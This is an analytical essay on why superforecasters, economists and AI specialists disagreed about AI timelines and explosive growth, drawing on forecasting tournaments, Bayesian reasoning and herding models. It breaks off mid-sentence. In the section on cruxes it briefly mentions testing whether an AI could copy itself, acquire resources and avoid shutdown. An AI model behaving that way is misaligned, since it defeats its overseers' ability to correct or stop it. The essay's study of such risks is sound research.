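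*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* quotes at length from the written arguments of superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament. When they argued from base rates, they relied mostly on the poor record of AI predictions, which several teams mentioned. One team noted about 75 years of optimism that had failed to allow for potential challenges, and others cited the futurist Ray Kurzweil's missed forecasts. AI winters appeared less directly, in a warning that earlier methods had expanded what AI could do "only to run up against the limits" of those methods. Fusion did not come up, and one team listed self-driving cars as evidence of how quickly AI was improving.

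*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that in 2025, LEAP panellists who expected few driverless taxis cited the industry's broken promises. The median superforecaster expected these cars to provide 8% of trips in 2030, compared with 20% for the median expert. But superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to earn 45% of the revenue from newly approved drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25%. Across all questions where the answer would clearly indicate more or less AI progress, the two groups' forecasts were statistically indistinguishable in 69% of cases, and superforecasters expected less progress in 26%.

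Panellists cited base rates most explicitly on a question about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. Many panellists who thought AI was unlikely to help solve one pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one in 25 years. Those who thought it likely mostly ignored the base rate or said that AI changed everything. The median expert and the median superforecaster both put the chance at about 20% by 2030. Mayland gave 40%, mainly because the head of Google DeepMind had said in early 2025 that his company was close to solving one. He gave only 2% for 2027, because the institute waits at least two years after publication before it recognises a solution.

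Forecasters can also disagree because they start from different reference classes. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who worried about AI wiping out humanity and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from what happened to large mammals when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on their continents. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90% that AI would exceed people at most economically relevant thinking by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

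The sceptics' reference class in that project therefore affected what they expected to happen after powerful AI arrived much more than whether they thought it was possible. They didn't treat powerful AI as a technology that would never arrive.

### Robin Hanson's century

The economist Robin Hanson, who had worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, used the outside view to reach an unusually late date for human-level AI. After returning to a conference in his old field in 2012, he estimated that the field had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration (Hanson 2012, *AI Progress Estimate*). Other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. At that pace, the remaining distance would take another 180 to 380 years. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away.

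Until 2017, Robin Hanson kept asking AI experts how far their own subfields had moved toward human-level ability in the previous 20 years. A researcher in robotic grasping said less than 1% of the way, Melanie Mitchell said 5% for reasoning by analogy, and Claire Cardie said 20% for language. In constraint satisfaction, computers had passed people long before.

Timelines extrapolated from researchers' estimates of past progress depend heavily on who is asked. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extrapolated the responses Hanson collected and got a median of 372 years from 2020 until human-level AI. The same calculation on a larger 2016 survey of machine learning researchers gave 36 years. Experience explains part of the difference. In the 2016 survey, answers from the eight respondents with at least twenty years in their subfield implied 142 years, while answers from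 those with less than ten years implied 24. Newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen, or most of the progress may have been recent.

If progress is accelerating, the straight-line calculation greatly overestimates the time remaining. A field that covers 5% of the distance in twenty years would need another 380 years at a constant pace, but a little under 40 if its pace doubles every decade throughout. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said progress in their subfield was speeding up, although most of the people Hanson asked in 2012 had seen no acceleration.

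Hanson's method also assumes that AI subfields progress separately, and it estimates when the typical one will reach human level. Large language models broke that assumption, because the same systems improved at translation, programming and answering questions at the same time. Few people could have known this in 2012. But Hanson still thought human-level AI was at least a century away when AI Impacts interviewed him in 2019 (Bergal, 2019, *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI*). In TheBlaze's *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he gives a median estimate of roughly 2150 and argues that demonstrations as impressive as today's have appeared every decade since 1950.

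He is one of the few economists who published a date for human-level AI, so his estimate helps show how an economist could arrive at a very late one. But unlike the typical economist, he had spent eight years in AI research and surveyed the field's veterans, so his estimate is weak evidence of what other economists expected.

### Trends as the rival reference class

Mayland's forecast of driverless taxis shows that an outside view can start from a trend instead of a list of failed predictions. For AI, the obvious trends are growing computing power and rising test scores. Someone who extended those trends in 2022 got much earlier dates for advanced AI than someone who counted failed predictions.

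Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected the trends to weaken. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares their forecasts with the ranges that Epoch AI used in a model of AI timelines. Epoch AI's range for annual growth in spending on the largest training runs was 34–91%, while the superforecasters' forecasts implied 6–11%. The tournament's experts were also far below Epoch AI, at 6–20%. Over ten years, spending would multiply by almost 3 at 11% annual growth, by 19 at 34%, and by about 650 at 91%.

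The forecasters had reason to expect a slowdown. One team calculated that if the trend up to 2018 had continued, a single training run would have cost $200 billion by about 2024, more than even the largest companies could afford. No company came near spending that much on one run, but growth could slow considerably from its fastest pace without falling to 11% a year.

Forecasters can also misjudge AI progress by expecting test scores to revert to the mean, as many quantities do. A football team will probably do worse after an unusually good month, and a forecaster who applies this to AI will expect a year of rapid progress to be followed by a more ordinary one. But a benchmark score typically follows an S-shaped curve, with a maximum of 100%. The table shows an invented benchmark on which the odds of a correct answer rise about 4.5-fold every year.

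| Year | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | – |
| 1 | 8% | 6 |
| 2 | 29% | 21 |
| 3 | 65% | 36 |
| 4 | 89% | 24 |
| 5 | 97% | 8 |

After year 2, the average gain so far is between 13 and 14 points. A forecaster who expects a return to that average predicts 43% for year 3, but the score is 65%. The underlying improvement is steady, but on this curve scores rise fastest near 50%. A football team's good month is partly luck, whereas a new AI model usually keeps most of what the last one could do. Mayland similarly says the AI that mathematicians already use is "not going to get worse".

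LEAP's panellists drew opposite conclusions from the S-curve when asked about FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The best score on its main tiers was 29% in August 2025. One panellist expected bigger jumps as scores approached 50%, while others thought the fastest progress was over and the curve would soon flatten. At 29%, the second view makes sense only if something keeps scores well below 100%, and many of the sceptics thought the design of current AI systems would do so. Several panellists pointed to the hardest tier, where AI then solved fewer than 10% of the problems.

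Extrapolating progress on a benchmark is much safer than extrapolating progress in AI generally, because a benchmark has a known maximum score. One XPT team pointed out that nobody can tell where an S-curve will bend during its early, exponential part. That is a good reason to be uncertain about AGI, but it gives little reason to expect progress to slow soon.

### How far should a surprise move a sceptic?

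A sceptic who starts from a low base rate should still change their mind as evidence comes in. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ its probability if the claim is false).

Three invented reference classes give different starting probabilities for the claim that developers will build AGI by 2040: 1% for confident predictions of human-level AI, 10% for technologies that people called revolutionary, and 30% for goals that a large and well-funded scientific field is pursuing. In this example, AI then passes four difficult tests years before most forecasters expected, and a surprise of this kind is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

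If the four surprises are independent, each doubles the odds, and together they multiply the odds by 16. But one cause, such as a larger training run, may have raised all four scores. The last three surprises would then add no evidence once the first is known, and the odds would only double. If the surprises are partly independent, the first might double the odds and each later one multiply them by 1.2, for a combined factor of about 3.5.

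| Starting probability | One shared cause | Partly independent | Fully independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 3% | 14% |
| 10% | 18% | 28% | 64% |
| 30% | 46% | 60% | 87% |

Two people can therefore see the same four results, apply the same rule correctly and end up at 2% and 87%. They disagree about which reference class to start from and how much new information each surprise contained. More benchmark results of the same kind will settle only part of that disagreement.

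Real benchmark surprises are probably far from independent, since a better model tends to improve at mathematics, programming and exams together. But a single cause that improves everything at once is roughly what one would expect on the way to general intelligence, so the first surprise might justify more than a doubling.

Superforecasters seem to have changed their minds only modestly by this measure. In a rough comparison of the XPT and LEAP, their estimated chance of AGI rose from 20.5% by 2050 to about 40% by 2047, which multiplies the odds by about 2.6.

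### Counting years of failure

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asks when someone should expect AGI if they know only how long researchers have tried to build it, how much effort they have put in, and that they haven't succeeded. This is a very pure outside view, since it ignores how good AI has become. It is also a reply to the argument that decades of failure make success unlikely soon.

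Davidson treats each year since 1956, when AI began as a field, as a trial that could have produced AGI. The forecaster chooses a probability of success in the first year, 1/X, and lowers it after every failure. In his main version, after n failed years the chance of success in the next m years is

m / (X + n + m − 1).

By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures. For the 16 years to 2036, the formula gives:

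| Chance of success in the first year | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 20% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 300 | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% |

The first row is Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the probability of events that have never happened. Davidson rejects it because it implies that the founders of AI had an even chance of succeeding in their first year. He prefers a first-year chance between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, based on how long other ambitious research projects, transformative technologies and mathematical conjectures have taken.

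Sixty-four years of failure to develop AGI lower its estimated annual chance only slightly, from an initial 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. Anyone who puts the probability of AGI by 2036 below about 5% must have believed from the outset that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

Calendar years may also be a poor way to count trials, because far more people work on AI and far more computers are used for AI research now than in 1956. The central estimate for 2036 rises to 8% if each 1% increase in total research effort counts as a trial, and to 15% if each 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest systems does. Davidson combines the three versions, allows a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and arrives at 8%, with a plausible range of 1–18%.

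This outside view gives a higher probability of AGI before 2030 than the superforecasters did, but a lower one before 2050 or 2100. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) puts Davidson's probabilities at about 6% before 2030, 11% before 2050 and 20% before 2100. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave 1%, 20.5% and 74.8% for the same dates.

Their 1% isn't absurd even on Davidson's approach. When his formula counts only calendar years, it gives 2% for 2023 to 2030 at the central setting and 0.7% at the lowest. He also thinks its near-term figures are too high, because it leaves out how far the AI of 2021 was from AGI. But anyone who counted research effort or computing power instead of years would have struggled to get as low as 1%.

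### Who picks the failures?

Lists of overhyped technologies usually contain the ones that failed. Electricity and the internet also had extravagant promoters, but people stopped calling them hype once they worked. A fair reference class would include every technology that looked promising at the time, whether or not it succeeded. Hanson tried to avoid a similar bias by asking experts about each subfield as people had defined it twenty years earlier, so that nobody could pick out the successful parts afterwards.

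The bias can also be in the opposite direction. In the discussion below Open Philanthropy's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines*, Davidson says his examples of fast technological progress took more than 50 years on average, even though the list omits the many failed projects. He also admits knowing AGI hadn't arrived may have made his starting probabilities too low.

Overhyped technologies can arrive late without failing. Self-driving cars missed their deadlines by years, but by 2025 Waymo was more than doubling its service annually. *The AI Progress Paradox* suggests that such delays happen because some problems show their full difficulty only after engineers have solved the first parts. If AGI is like that, a forecaster might add ten years to the enthusiasts' dates, which would move a forecast of 2030 to 2040 but would not justify a date in the 2060s.

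The record of AI predictions is itself mixed. Forecasts from the 1950s to the 1980s were mostly far too early, but by 2022 several XPT teams had noticed that machine learning was reaching milestones sooner than experts expected.

The choice of reference class affects growth forecasts too. Bayesian Investor, a blogger who was one of the superforecasters in Karger and colleagues' study, complains in *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026) that other participants anchored too heavily on "the most salient historical base rates". The blogger forecast American growth of 32% a year between 2030 and 2050, relying partly on Robin Hanson's model, in which farming and industry each moved the world economy to a much faster rate of growth. The outside view can imply either centuries without human-level AI or growth faster than any country has ever seen, depending on which part of Hanson's work one starts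 from.

### Was the scepticism reasonable in 2022?

There is a fair case that the superforecasters' forecasts were reasonable. They finished them before ChatGPT came out, when every earlier prediction that human-level AI was close had failed and most AI researchers expected it to take decades. They still thought AGI more likely than not by 2100. Later forecasts by people who work closely with AI can also underestimate its progress. A researcher at METR, which measures what AI can do, reports in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) that forecasts of AI's software skills made in January 2026 looked much too conservative within weeks.

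But the XPT teams already had evidence of faster progress. One team wrote that GPT-3 and the new image generators had surprised most people, and that Metaculus's date for AGI had moved 15 years closer in a few months. The superforecasters discussed this, and their forecasts converged. On the question about Nick Bostrom declaring AGI, the spread of their forecasts narrowed by 42% during the tournament, while the spread among the handful of AI specialists tripled. Agreement among forecasters who share a method is weaker evidence than it looks, because they may all have started from the same reference class.

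Uncertainty about which reference class to use should have raised the forecast. Suppose a superforecaster in 2022 gave 80% weight to the record of failed AI predictions, which implied a 1% chance of AGI by 2030, and 20% to trends in computing power and test scores, which implied a 15% chance. The combined forecast would be 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 15% = 3.8%, close to the 3% that the tournament's experts gave. A low forecast for 2030 was reasonable, but 1% was too low to reflect much doubt about the choice of reference class.

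## Contact with frontier models and with the arguments

Economists and superforecasters may have expected advanced AI later simply because they knew less about AI than the specialists did. They may not have used frontier models, the most capable ones of the day, or may never have heard the full case for expecting transformative AI soon. If so, trying the models or hearing the arguments should have changed their forecasts.

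### People who tried the models

Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, was sceptical of ChatGPT when it came out in 2022, because it made too many mistakes for most professional work. According to the Oman Observer, he changed his mind in late 2024, when OpenAI released a model that could reason through a question step by step. He began to think AI might matter as much as the Industrial Revolution. Molly Kinder, who studies AI at the Brookings Institution, changed her mind more recently, while experimenting with "agents", AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. She realised she no longer needed college students for basic research. She thinks more senior jobs that involve clients or strategy may be safe for now.

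The superforecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he judged that they had come close. He had been working with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters, and had seen its agent read election results in Amharic to answer a question about Ethiopia. He says a model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week.

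His work with Preseen gives him a stake in the subject. Direct use was only part of what persuaded him. He also cites two developments that someone could have learned about without using an agent: AI's solutions to open problems in mathematics, and a Metaculus tournament in which AI agents held five of the top ten places.

These stories support the information explanation less than they first seem to. De Neufville thinks his 2025 verdict was probably right at the time, and the model that persuaded Imas did not exist when he was a sceptic. Both responded reasonably to better technology. The information explanation accounts for the 2022 gap only if specialists had learned something from the models of that time that other people missed. But superforecasters in the XPT, a tournament held that year, already knew about GPT-3 and the new image generators.

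### Cause and selection

A journalist looking for economists who changed their minds after using AI will find some, but the story will leave out those who tried an agent and kept their views. Surveys have a similar problem, because people who already think AI is important have more reason to use it. In an invented example, 50 economists expect AGI in 2035, another 50 expect it in 2055, and using AI changes nobody's mind. Forty of the first group use frontier models, but only ten of the second do. The average date is then 2039 among users and 2051 among non-users, a 12-year gap that comes entirely from who chose to use the models.

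No published survey or experiment seems to have measured how using frontier models affects people's timelines, and there are only hints in the existing panels. Computer scientists presumably use AI more than economists do, yet they gave rapid progress a slightly lower probability than economists did in LEAP's February 2026 survey. Between 2025 and 2026, LEAP's panellists came to expect a larger impact from AI, but they were exposed to new models, news coverage and research results over the same months.

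The shift among economists also extended well beyond a few enthusiastic users. Associated Press' *Hundreds of economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) describes an open letter in which top economists, computer scientists and technology executives warned that AI might become "radically more powerful" within ten years. Some economists changed their views because of statistics. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas wrote in March 2026 that revised national figures were starting to show gains from AI, and that Jason Furman, President Obama's former chief economic adviser, now agreed.

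People can be impressed by AI without changing their growth forecasts much. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) call themselves "extremely bullish" and think an explosion in capabilities has already begun. They still consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline.

They argue that double-digit growth requires several things to happen together. Automation has to spread quickly through the whole economy, and people have to keep spending heavily on the things it makes cheap. Firms have to invest to produce the extra output, and someone has to buy it. AI also has to automate research and speed up technological progress enormously, and AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of what the economy gains. Trying a better model gives some evidence about whether AI can automate research, and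 perhaps about cyberattacks, but it gives little evidence about what people will buy.

Moll and Imas also suspect that close contact with AI leads people at AI companies to expect too much growth, because they extrapolate from their own surroundings. A programmer who has watched AI take over most of their work in a year has good evidence about programming but not much about hospitals or building sites. This is a plausible explanation for the most extreme forecasts, but nobody has tested it either.

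### Models the public had not seen

Some evidence was unavailable to outsiders. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, while the XPT was under way, and released it in March 2023. The superforecasters submitted their final forecasts without seeing GPT-4, which a small number of people had been testing for months.

Like the superforecasters, most AI specialists couldn't use GPT-4 in 2022, including those at universities and policy institutes. Early access therefore helps explain why people inside the leading companies were more bullish than everyone else, but it explains much less of the difference between specialists in general and superforecasters. The leading companies still have stronger models than the ones they sell, so an economist who uses the best public model every day is seeing slightly old technology. A lag of some months could matter a lot for a forecast about next year,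 but it can't explain much of a disagreement about 2050.

### The tournament's question about explosive growth

The XPT was meant to test whether arguments would bring the groups' forecasts closer together. Participants explained their reasoning to one another and could earn rewards for predicting the other group's forecasts, which gave them a reason to understand the opposing case. One question asked for the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100.

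Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the superforecasters' median fell from 5% to 2.5%, while the AI experts' median stayed at 25%. The ratio between the two medians therefore grew from five to ten.

The fall to 2.5% may be partly noise. In a follow-up survey, the superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance of such growth by 2070, even though an event can't be more likely by 2070 than by 2100. The experts' 25% may also depend on very few people, since only five AI specialists answered the tournament's question about AGI. Still, months of discussion did not move the superforecasters towards 25%.

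Critics of the tournament thought the discussion had been too thin. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI and extinction, and that a couple of months, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, who took part, criticised his own side, saying he had spent so much time among people who took AI seriously that he was unprepared to explain to a sceptic why it was underrated. He also noticed no participants with substantial expertise in machine learning.

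### Eight weeks of adversarial collaboration

The Forecasting Research Institute tested these objections in April and May 2023 through an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to state each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the exercise. It involved 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants, whose dates for AI displacing humans were four centuries apart. The main question was whether, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

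The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century might be the most important in history, and most of them attended question sessions with experts on AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The organisers asked for roughly 24 to 80 hours of work. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31, so a lack of effort by the sceptics is unlikely to explain the result.

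| Median chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |

Even the small convergence was partly a response to the news. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4 came out.

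Misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main reason the two groups disagreed. At the end, the researchers asked everyone for the best three arguments on each side, and each group's summary of the other's arguments mostly matched what the other had written. However, a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* pointed out that the worried group's own list began with the claim that many things must go right for humanity to survive, and that the sceptics left this out of their version. The sceptics' own list began with nearly the opposite claim, that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out. Each group treated a different outcome as the default and asked the other to prove every step away from it.

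### What would have changed their minds

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts of catastrophe. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and the group made quick forecasts on 33 of them. For each one, a participant estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers worked out the remaining number from the identity

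P(catastrophe) = P(event) × P(catastrophe if it happens) + P(no event) × P(catastrophe if it doesn't).

In an illustration from Rosenberg and colleagues, a worried participant starts with a forecast of 25% and gives some event a 20% chance. If the event happens, the forecast drops to 6.2%. If it doesn't, the forecast must rise to 29.7%, because 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of opponents. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were poor cruxes. Sceptics could watch AI get much better at mathematics or programming and still think extinction very unlikely.

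The sceptics generally distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. Both groups also expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. The researchers think this is probably because people assume a trusted colleague who changes position has seen important new evidence, though simple deference would produce the same pattern.

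The project has two serious limits as evidence about timelines. The groups already put the chance that AI would exceed people at most economically relevant thinking by 2100 at around 90%, so there was little disagreement on that question for the debate to resolve. Some sceptics expected a long wait, and one wrote that AGI is "much harder than experts think, and will take longer." The organisers also picked sceptics who had given extinction from AI less than a 1% chance in the XPT. These people had already heard months of arguments without being persuaded. An economist hearing the arguments for the first time might be easier to persuade.

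Some evidence suggests that newcomers find the arguments for AI risk persuasive. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed an audience at Harvard before and after Nate Soares argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it.

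The study had no comparison group, Soares was both the speaker and an author, and people answered minutes after hearing him. Before the talk, people who had heard a great deal about AI risk gave about the same estimates as people who had heard little. This fits the information explanation badly, because the well-informed should have started higher if the arguments had a large and lasting effect. But this audience had chosen to attend, and its median estimate was already around 50%, so the comparison is weak evidence about sceptical economists.

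Failure to agree also occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of the scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations described some change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated.

### Weak arguments and strong starting beliefs

An essayist in Asterisk, who is sceptical about explosive growth and has debated it for years, attributes the stalemate to weak arguments on both sides. The essayist thinks people are right not to change their views much when the evidence is weak. Their forecasts then stay close to their starting beliefs, which come from a lifetime of experience mostly unrelated to AI.

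The essay's example is Jones and Tonetti's growth model, which produces ordinary growth under some assumptions and explosive growth under others. A reader who doubts explosive growth can accept every equation in the model and still reject the assumptions that lead to it.

To move a superforecaster from 5% to 25% on the growth question, an argument would have to multiply their odds by a little over six. Moving a sceptic from 0.1% to 25% on existential catastrophe would take a factor of about 330. It would be surprising if an essay or a video call changed someone's forecast that much.

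The essay acknowledges that calling an argument weak because it failed to persuade is close to circular, since people can also ignore good arguments. But weak arguments would account for something the information explanation does not easily explain. Superforecasters hardly moved during the debates, then moved a long way on AGI between 2022 and 2026. The arguments were much the same in both periods, but the AI had changed. Explosive growth has had no comparable demonstration, and the old disagreement about it persists.

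### An old prediction that seemed to come true

The economist Kevin Bryan reviewed seven books on the economics of AI to help his colleagues understand the other side of the debate. *Kevin Bryan on the economic impacts of AI* (2025) summarises the review, which covered Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* alongside books on cheap prediction, the value of data and the use of AI at work. Bryan wrote that economists who want a public role in the debate must at least understand "the economic model in the heads" of the people they are addressing. Many didn't, and their reading may be part of the reason. An economist who had read only the other six books would have learned a good deal about AI as a business tool and much less about machines that replace human labour altogether.

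Bryan also calls it "simply a fact" that the typical view of AI researchers and laboratory heads is closer to Aschenbrenner's than to more moderate analyses. That may be true of the laboratory heads, but it does not fit the AI specialists in Karger and colleagues' study well. Their median forecast for American growth was 2.5% a year up to 2030 and 3% in the late 2040s. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the decade ahead could see growth of 30% a year or more.

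Bryan traces the specialists' confidence to two decades of breakthroughs in computer science. But those breakthroughs don't by themselves imply that AI will matter more than the internet, or will do so within a few years. Part of the confidence probably comes from a much older prediction.

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that an "ultraintelligent machine" could be the last invention people needed to make. The roboticist Hans Moravec put a date on the idea in *Mind Children* (1988), forecasting that affordable machines would match the human brain's computing power in roughly the 2020s. He estimated how much computation the retina performs, scaled this up to the whole brain, and extended the trend in computing power. Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil spread similar forecasts, which influenced Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind.

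Few people paid attention to Moravec's forecast in the 2000s, when progress in AI looked slow. Then language models took off at about the time he had named. People who had believed the forecast saw a decades-old prediction coming true, which gave them reason to trust the rest of it, including the claim that AI would transform the world soon after reaching human level. Economists who had never taken it seriously saw another important technology, so the two groups could both update correctly on the same news and end up further apart.

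The prediction deserves some credit, but less than its believers may give it. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ enormously, so the same method could have produced many other dates. Enough computing power also doesn't produce intelligence unless somebody discovers how to use it. And a correct date for the technology would not confirm the theory's claims about the economy afterwards.

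Outsiders probably also knew of the theory. XPT teams cited Kurzweil's missed forecasts as a reason for doubt, so at least some superforecasters knew his work and distrusted it. The theory probably best explains the views of the most bullish specialists, since most AI researchers surveyed in the early 2020s expected human-level AI to take decades.

### An experiment on the effect of use

Researchers could measure how much contact with frontier models and with the arguments affects forecasts by assigning it at random. They would ask economists and superforecasters to forecast AI capabilities, adoption and growth, then divide them into four groups. One group would spend 20 hours using the best available agent for their own work. Another would do the same with a model from two years earlier, to show how much of any change came simply from spending time on AI. A third would spend 20 hours on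 the best arguments for short timelines and the best replies to them. The fourth would only make forecasts.

Everyone would forecast again after one month and after six months. Some questions should have answers within a year to test accuracy, because using frontier models could shorten people's timelines without making them more accurate.

The study would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

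n = 15.7 × (σ/δ)²

people, where δ is the effect on the log-odds of a forecast and σ is the standard deviation of people's changes. If σ is 1 and δ is 0.3, enough to turn a 20% forecast into 25%, each group needs about 175 people. That is 700 in total, several times the number of economists and superforecasters in Karger and colleagues' study. At the $100 an hour that study paid, the 20-hour assignments alone would cost about $1 million.

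The same design could test Moll and Imas's suspicion about insiders if AI specialists spent their 20 hours in a hospital, insurance office or construction firm and then forecast growth again.

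## Professional incentives and reputation

Some economists and superforecasters may have taken advanced AI more seriously than they let on. Colleagues would have remembered an economist who wrongly predicted in 2022 that growth would reach 20%. A forecast of 2% was safe even if growth turned out much higher, because almost everyone else would have made the same mistake. If careers and scoring systems favoured caution, published forecasts would have shown advanced AI arriving later and having smaller effects than the forecasters believed.

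### What economists can publish

Economists usually have to show that a model fits past data before their colleagues will trust its forecasts. Acemoglu calibrated his very low estimate of AI's effect on productivity to existing data, and Jones and Tonetti fitted their model to more than seventy years of American growth. No such data exist for AI that replaces all human labour, so an economist who expects it can describe it in theory but can't estimate its effects in the way referees prefer.

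Economists such as Aghion and Korinek published theories of explosive growth, but these described what would follow if machines could do everything, and few economists attached a date or a probability to them. Economists seem to have accepted extreme scenarios from their colleagues more readily than extreme forecasts.

Publication is also slow. According to Karger and colleagues, Aghion and Bunel's 2024 estimate relied on a study of the tasks that could be done by GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained in 2022. Nordhaus's tests for a singularity were published six years after the first draft. An economist's latest paper may therefore describe AI that is several years old. But this delay can't explain a late forecast in a survey, where economists can use everything they know when they answer.

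### Reputational herding

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who care about their reputations may copy one another and ignore their own information. In their model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest, and each has a private signal about whether the investment will be profitable. Smart managers get informative signals and dumb ones get noise, but nobody knows who is smart. The labour market later judges both managers by their decisions and the outcome. Smart managers tend to get the same signal, so managers who make different decisions both look less smart, and the second is better off making the same decision as the first.

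Forecasters can end up in the same position. In an invented example, half of all economists are smart and read the evidence correctly 90% of the time, while the other half guess at random, so economists are right 70% of the time on average. Everyone starts with a 60% chance of ordinary growth and a 40% chance of explosive growth. The first economist sees evidence for ordinary growth and says so, which raises its probability to 78%. The second has private evidence for explosive growth, which cancels out the first economist's evidence and returns the second's estimate for ordinary growth to 60%.

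Suppose observers take forecasts at face value. They will give an economist who turns out to be right a 64% chance of being smart, and one who turns out to be wrong a 17% chance. The second economist's expected reputation is

- predicting ordinary growth: 0.6 × 64% + 0.4 × 17% ≈ 45%
- predicting explosive growth: 0.4 × 64% + 0.6 × 17% ≈ 36%

So the second economist predicts ordinary growth. The forecast is honest, because ordinary growth does look more likely, but nobody else learns about the contrary evidence. A third economist who understands this learns nothing from the second forecast and faces the same choice. A hundred economists could publicly agree based on one person's evidence.

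The economists in this example make independent mistakes. Scharfstein and Stein thought herding required smart people's mistakes to be similar, but Ottaviani and Sørensen's *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment* (2000) showed this is necessary only in special cases, such as when everyone starts at exactly 50%.

*Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen, 2013) explains how reputation can also distort numerical forecasts. Suppose the consensus is 2% growth, an economist's own research points to 10%, and the two deserve equal weight, so the honest forecast is 6%. Observers can infer from that forecast that the research pointed to 10%, and if growth turns out to be 6%, as the economist expects, the research will look badly wrong. A forecast of 4% would instead suggest that the research pointed to 6%. Once observers expect economists to shade their forecasts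 in this way, they stop taking the number literally and learn only which side of the consensus the economist is on.

Forecasters shade their predictions less when they expect someone to check them against the outcome. In Marinovic and colleagues' model, forecasters who cared only about reputation would repeat the consensus if nobody ever observed the outcome. Forecasts for 2050 come close to this case, because many forecasters will have retired before anyone can score their predictions.

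### Do professional forecasters herd?

Forecasters may also want to stand out. If most of the attention goes to the most accurate forecaster, being right brings more recognition when few others are right, so forecasters have a reason to exaggerate their differences from the consensus.

Studies of professional macroeconomic forecasters have found signs of both motives. Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, found that forecasters made more radical forecasts as they became older and more established, which suggests that the younger ones were protecting their reputations. Stark (1997), in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, got contradictory results from a different survey, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia publishes without names. (Stark's reply came out five years before the journal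 version of the paper it answered, which gives some idea of how slowly economists publish.)

Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, found nearly the opposite of herding in the Philadelphia survey. Forecasters gave too much weight to their own information and too little to public information, such as the average forecast from the previous survey. The Federal Reserve's internal forecasts, which stay secret for five years, showed no such bias. Gemmi and Valchev estimate that the forecasters' real beliefs were 20–80% less spread out than the forecasts they reported.

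Professional economic forecasters make predictions for the next year or so and compete for business. Academic economists have much less to gain from winning a forecasting contest. Marinovic and colleagues cite research in which financial analysts herded more when forecasting further ahead and when the environment was more uncertain. Herding is therefore more plausible in forecasts of AI in 2050 than in forecasts of next year's inflation, but that is an extrapolation from a very different kind of forecast.

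### What the Brier score rewards

Superforecasters earn their reputations from the Brier score, which rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p but reports r, the expected score is

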